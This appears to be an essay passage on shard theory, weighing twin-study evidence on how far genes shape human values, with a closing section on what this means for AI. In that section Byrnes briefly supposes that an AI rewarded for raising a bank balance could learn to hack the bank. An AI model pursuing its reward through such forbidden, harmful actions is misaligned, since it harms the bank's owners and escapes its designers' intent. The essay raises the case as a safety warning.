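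Research on songbirds suggests that context can change how much a learned standard matters. Asterisk reports that the same circuits signal errors when a bird practises alone and suppress those signals when it sings to a mate. An innate mechanism may therefore determine when the learned standard applies.

### What twin studies can show

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objects to shard theory in *The heritability of human values* on the grounds that it makes people too much like blank slates. Heritability is the proportion of the differences between people in a given population that goes along with genetic differences. Researchers usually estimate it by comparing identical twins, who share essentially all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. The simplest method uses three formulas:

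- heritability = 2 × (r₁ − r₂)
- shared environment = 2 × r₂ − r₁
- non-shared environment = 1 − r₁

Here r₁ is the correlation between identical twins and r₂ the correlation between fraternal twins. As an invented example, correlations of 0.45 and 0.25 would give a heritability of 40%, with 5% for the environment that twins share and 55% for everything else, including experiences the twins don't share and errors in the questionnaire.

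The method assumes that both kinds of twins have equally similar environments. The estimate will be too high if people treat identical twins more alike in ways that affect their values. It will be too low if parents chose each other partly for their shared opinions, because fraternal twins will then share more than half of the relevant genetic differences.

The figures below come from four sources. *Beyond culture and the family* (2020) reviewed all the published twin studies of values such as tradition, achievement and concern for others. Pew Research Center describes a study of political views by Carolyn Funk and colleagues, PsyPost's *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* reports on moral judgements, and *The winding roads to adulthood* covers young adults.

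| What researchers measured | Who took part | Heritability |
|---|---|---|
| Broad personal values | Twins in all published studies | 24.5% to 85.7%, where significant |
| Political ideology | 1,192 twins born from 1947 to 1956 | Somewhat more than half |
| Concern for everyone's welfare equally | Australian twins | 58% |
| Willingness to harm some people for a greater good | Australian twins | 42% |
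| Concern for the environment | Young adult twins | 53% |
| Media use | Young adult twins | 51% |

Growing up in the same home usually made less difference than genes did. It had little effect on the moral judgements, and *Missing compared to what?* describes an analysis of four personality measures that found no effect. Resemblance between parents and children may therefore not come from upbringing. Schermer, Feather and colleagues, in *Phenotypic, Genetic, and Environmental Properties of the Portrait Values Questionnaire*, cite an average correlation of 0.44 between the values of parents and their sons. A separate comparison of 399 pairs of twins aged 7 to 11 with their parents attributed their resemblance mainly to shared genes. Most of the differences between the children came from influences that family members do not share.

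Miller adds that heritability often rises with age. For intelligence, he cites estimates of about 20% in infancy and 80% in adulthood. He argues that heritability should fall with age if genes only set up a few rewards before birth and experience shaped everything else.

Byrnes finds the rise unsurprising. He imagines Alice, whose innate rewards would make her sympathetic to authoritarian ideas. She never hears any as a sheltered child, but she does as an adult, and they appeal to her. He adds that innate rewards can change as the body develops, as they do at puberty.

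Even a genetic difference in the strength of a drive could have large effects. Byrnes once used a sum of logarithms to show how a creature could divide its time between two drives. With weights added, the formula is

reward = a × ln(time spent eating) + b × ln(time spent gaining status)

The logarithms make each extra hour worth less than the one before. The best plan is to spend a/(a + b) of the time eating, which is half if the weights are equal and a quarter if status has three times the weight. Two people could therefore live very differently without any gene specifying a job or a political party.

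Pope guessed that genes explain about half of the differences in values. He saw no conflict with shard theory, because the theory concerns how genes have their effects. The figures for media use support him, since natural selection cannot have produced an innate desire for smartphones. Genes can also act very indirectly. A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested that a person born small and weak has more to fear from aggressive people, and may learn to be more anxious.

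Miller replies that a theory can allow for innate rewards and still be a blank-slate theory if it leaves out the problems those rewards evolved to solve. He also suspects that experience cannot easily alter the most important reward circuits, because other people would exploit any way of changing what someone wants. This is the best argument here for the strong claim, and it fits the weak influence of parents. But the protection is far from complete, since recruiters persuade people to die for a cause.

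The larger difficulty is that heritability measures only differences between people. If everyone had an equally strong innate drive to eat, the drive would add nothing to heritability, however tightly it controlled what people wanted. Fuentes and Bird (2022), in *Heritability is a poor, if not unhelpful, measure*, go further and reject the idea that heritability measures the relative contributions of nature and nurture. The twin studies are good evidence that parents do not simply instill their values in their children, but they can't show how many different things the same child might have come to want.

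### What varies between cultures

Most twin studies compare people within one country, so they miss whatever makes countries differ. Røysamb, Moffitt and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide Well-Being*, raise this problem for research on happiness and use simulated twins to estimate the effects worldwide. The same reasoning applies to values. If the variance of some value within each country is 1, and genes account for 0.4 of it, its heritability within a country is 40%. If cultural differences between countries add another 0.5 to the variance, its heritability worldwide is 0.4/1.5, or 27%.

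Change over time is better evidence about the strong claim, because genes change little in a generation. Byrnes's example is same-sex marriage in the United States, which he says almost everybody once opposed and almost nobody opposes now. He exaggerates, but Gallup found that support rose from 27% in 1996 to about 70% in the early 2020s. People with much the same innate drives came to want a different law. Genes could still have influenced which people changed their minds first.

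Byrnes uses the example to argue that people keep learning throughout life instead of getting stuck with what they learned as children. As adults move, change jobs and meet new people, they try many ways of living and tend to settle on those that best suit their innate rewards. This would also explain why the effects of parenting fade. Parents can't see a child's thoughts and may praise the child a few times a day, while the child might find defiant thoughts rewarding 3,000 times a day.

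This process would favour the strong claim if people could try everything, but a commenter objected that a lifetime is too short to explore all the possible ways of living, so where a person starts still affects where they end up. For example, someone who might have loved the cello may never play one. Byrnes himself accepts that regional accents and some childhood phobias persist.

New technology shows that people can come to want new things, though innate drives still limit what those things can be. Chen and Macosko argue that refined sugar and social media exploit drives for energy-rich food and social approval, which evolved long before either existed.

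Laughter may work the same way. According to Asterisk, Byrnes proposes that a circuit in the hypothalamus triggers laughter when there are mild signs of danger but the situation is basically safe. A baby laughs at peekaboo, and an adult laughs at a joke that depends on knowing a particular politician. The innate signal would explain why people everywhere enjoy laughing, but not which jokes they like. Innate signals probably limit the general kinds of things people want much more than the particular things.

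### Uses for AI

Byrnes warns that the most obvious rewards for a brain-like AI are dangerous. An AI rewarded for increasing a bank balance might be useful until it learned to hack the bank. He therefore wants researchers to work out how the drives behind human kindness function.

Chen and Macosko compare language models to a learning subsystem without a proper steering subsystem. Developers usually align the models afterwards, by training them on people's judgements of their answers. Chen and Macosko suggest that such models lack the many opposing drives that evolution gave animals. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) proposes inferring the brain's reward and cost functions from behaviour, anatomy and recordings, without necessarily copying them exactly.

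If only the weak claim is true, human-like drives would not be enough to give an AI human values, because its values would also depend on its experience.

A more basic objection is that language models first learn to predict text, much of it written by people, and so pick up a great deal about human values before anyone rewards them. Marblestone accepts in Asterisk that if such models can become generally intelligent, Byrnes's theory has little to offer AI safety. Byrnes expects brain-like systems to overtake language models. However, developers also train language models with rewards, so his warning about badly chosen rewards applies to them even if the rest of his theory does not.
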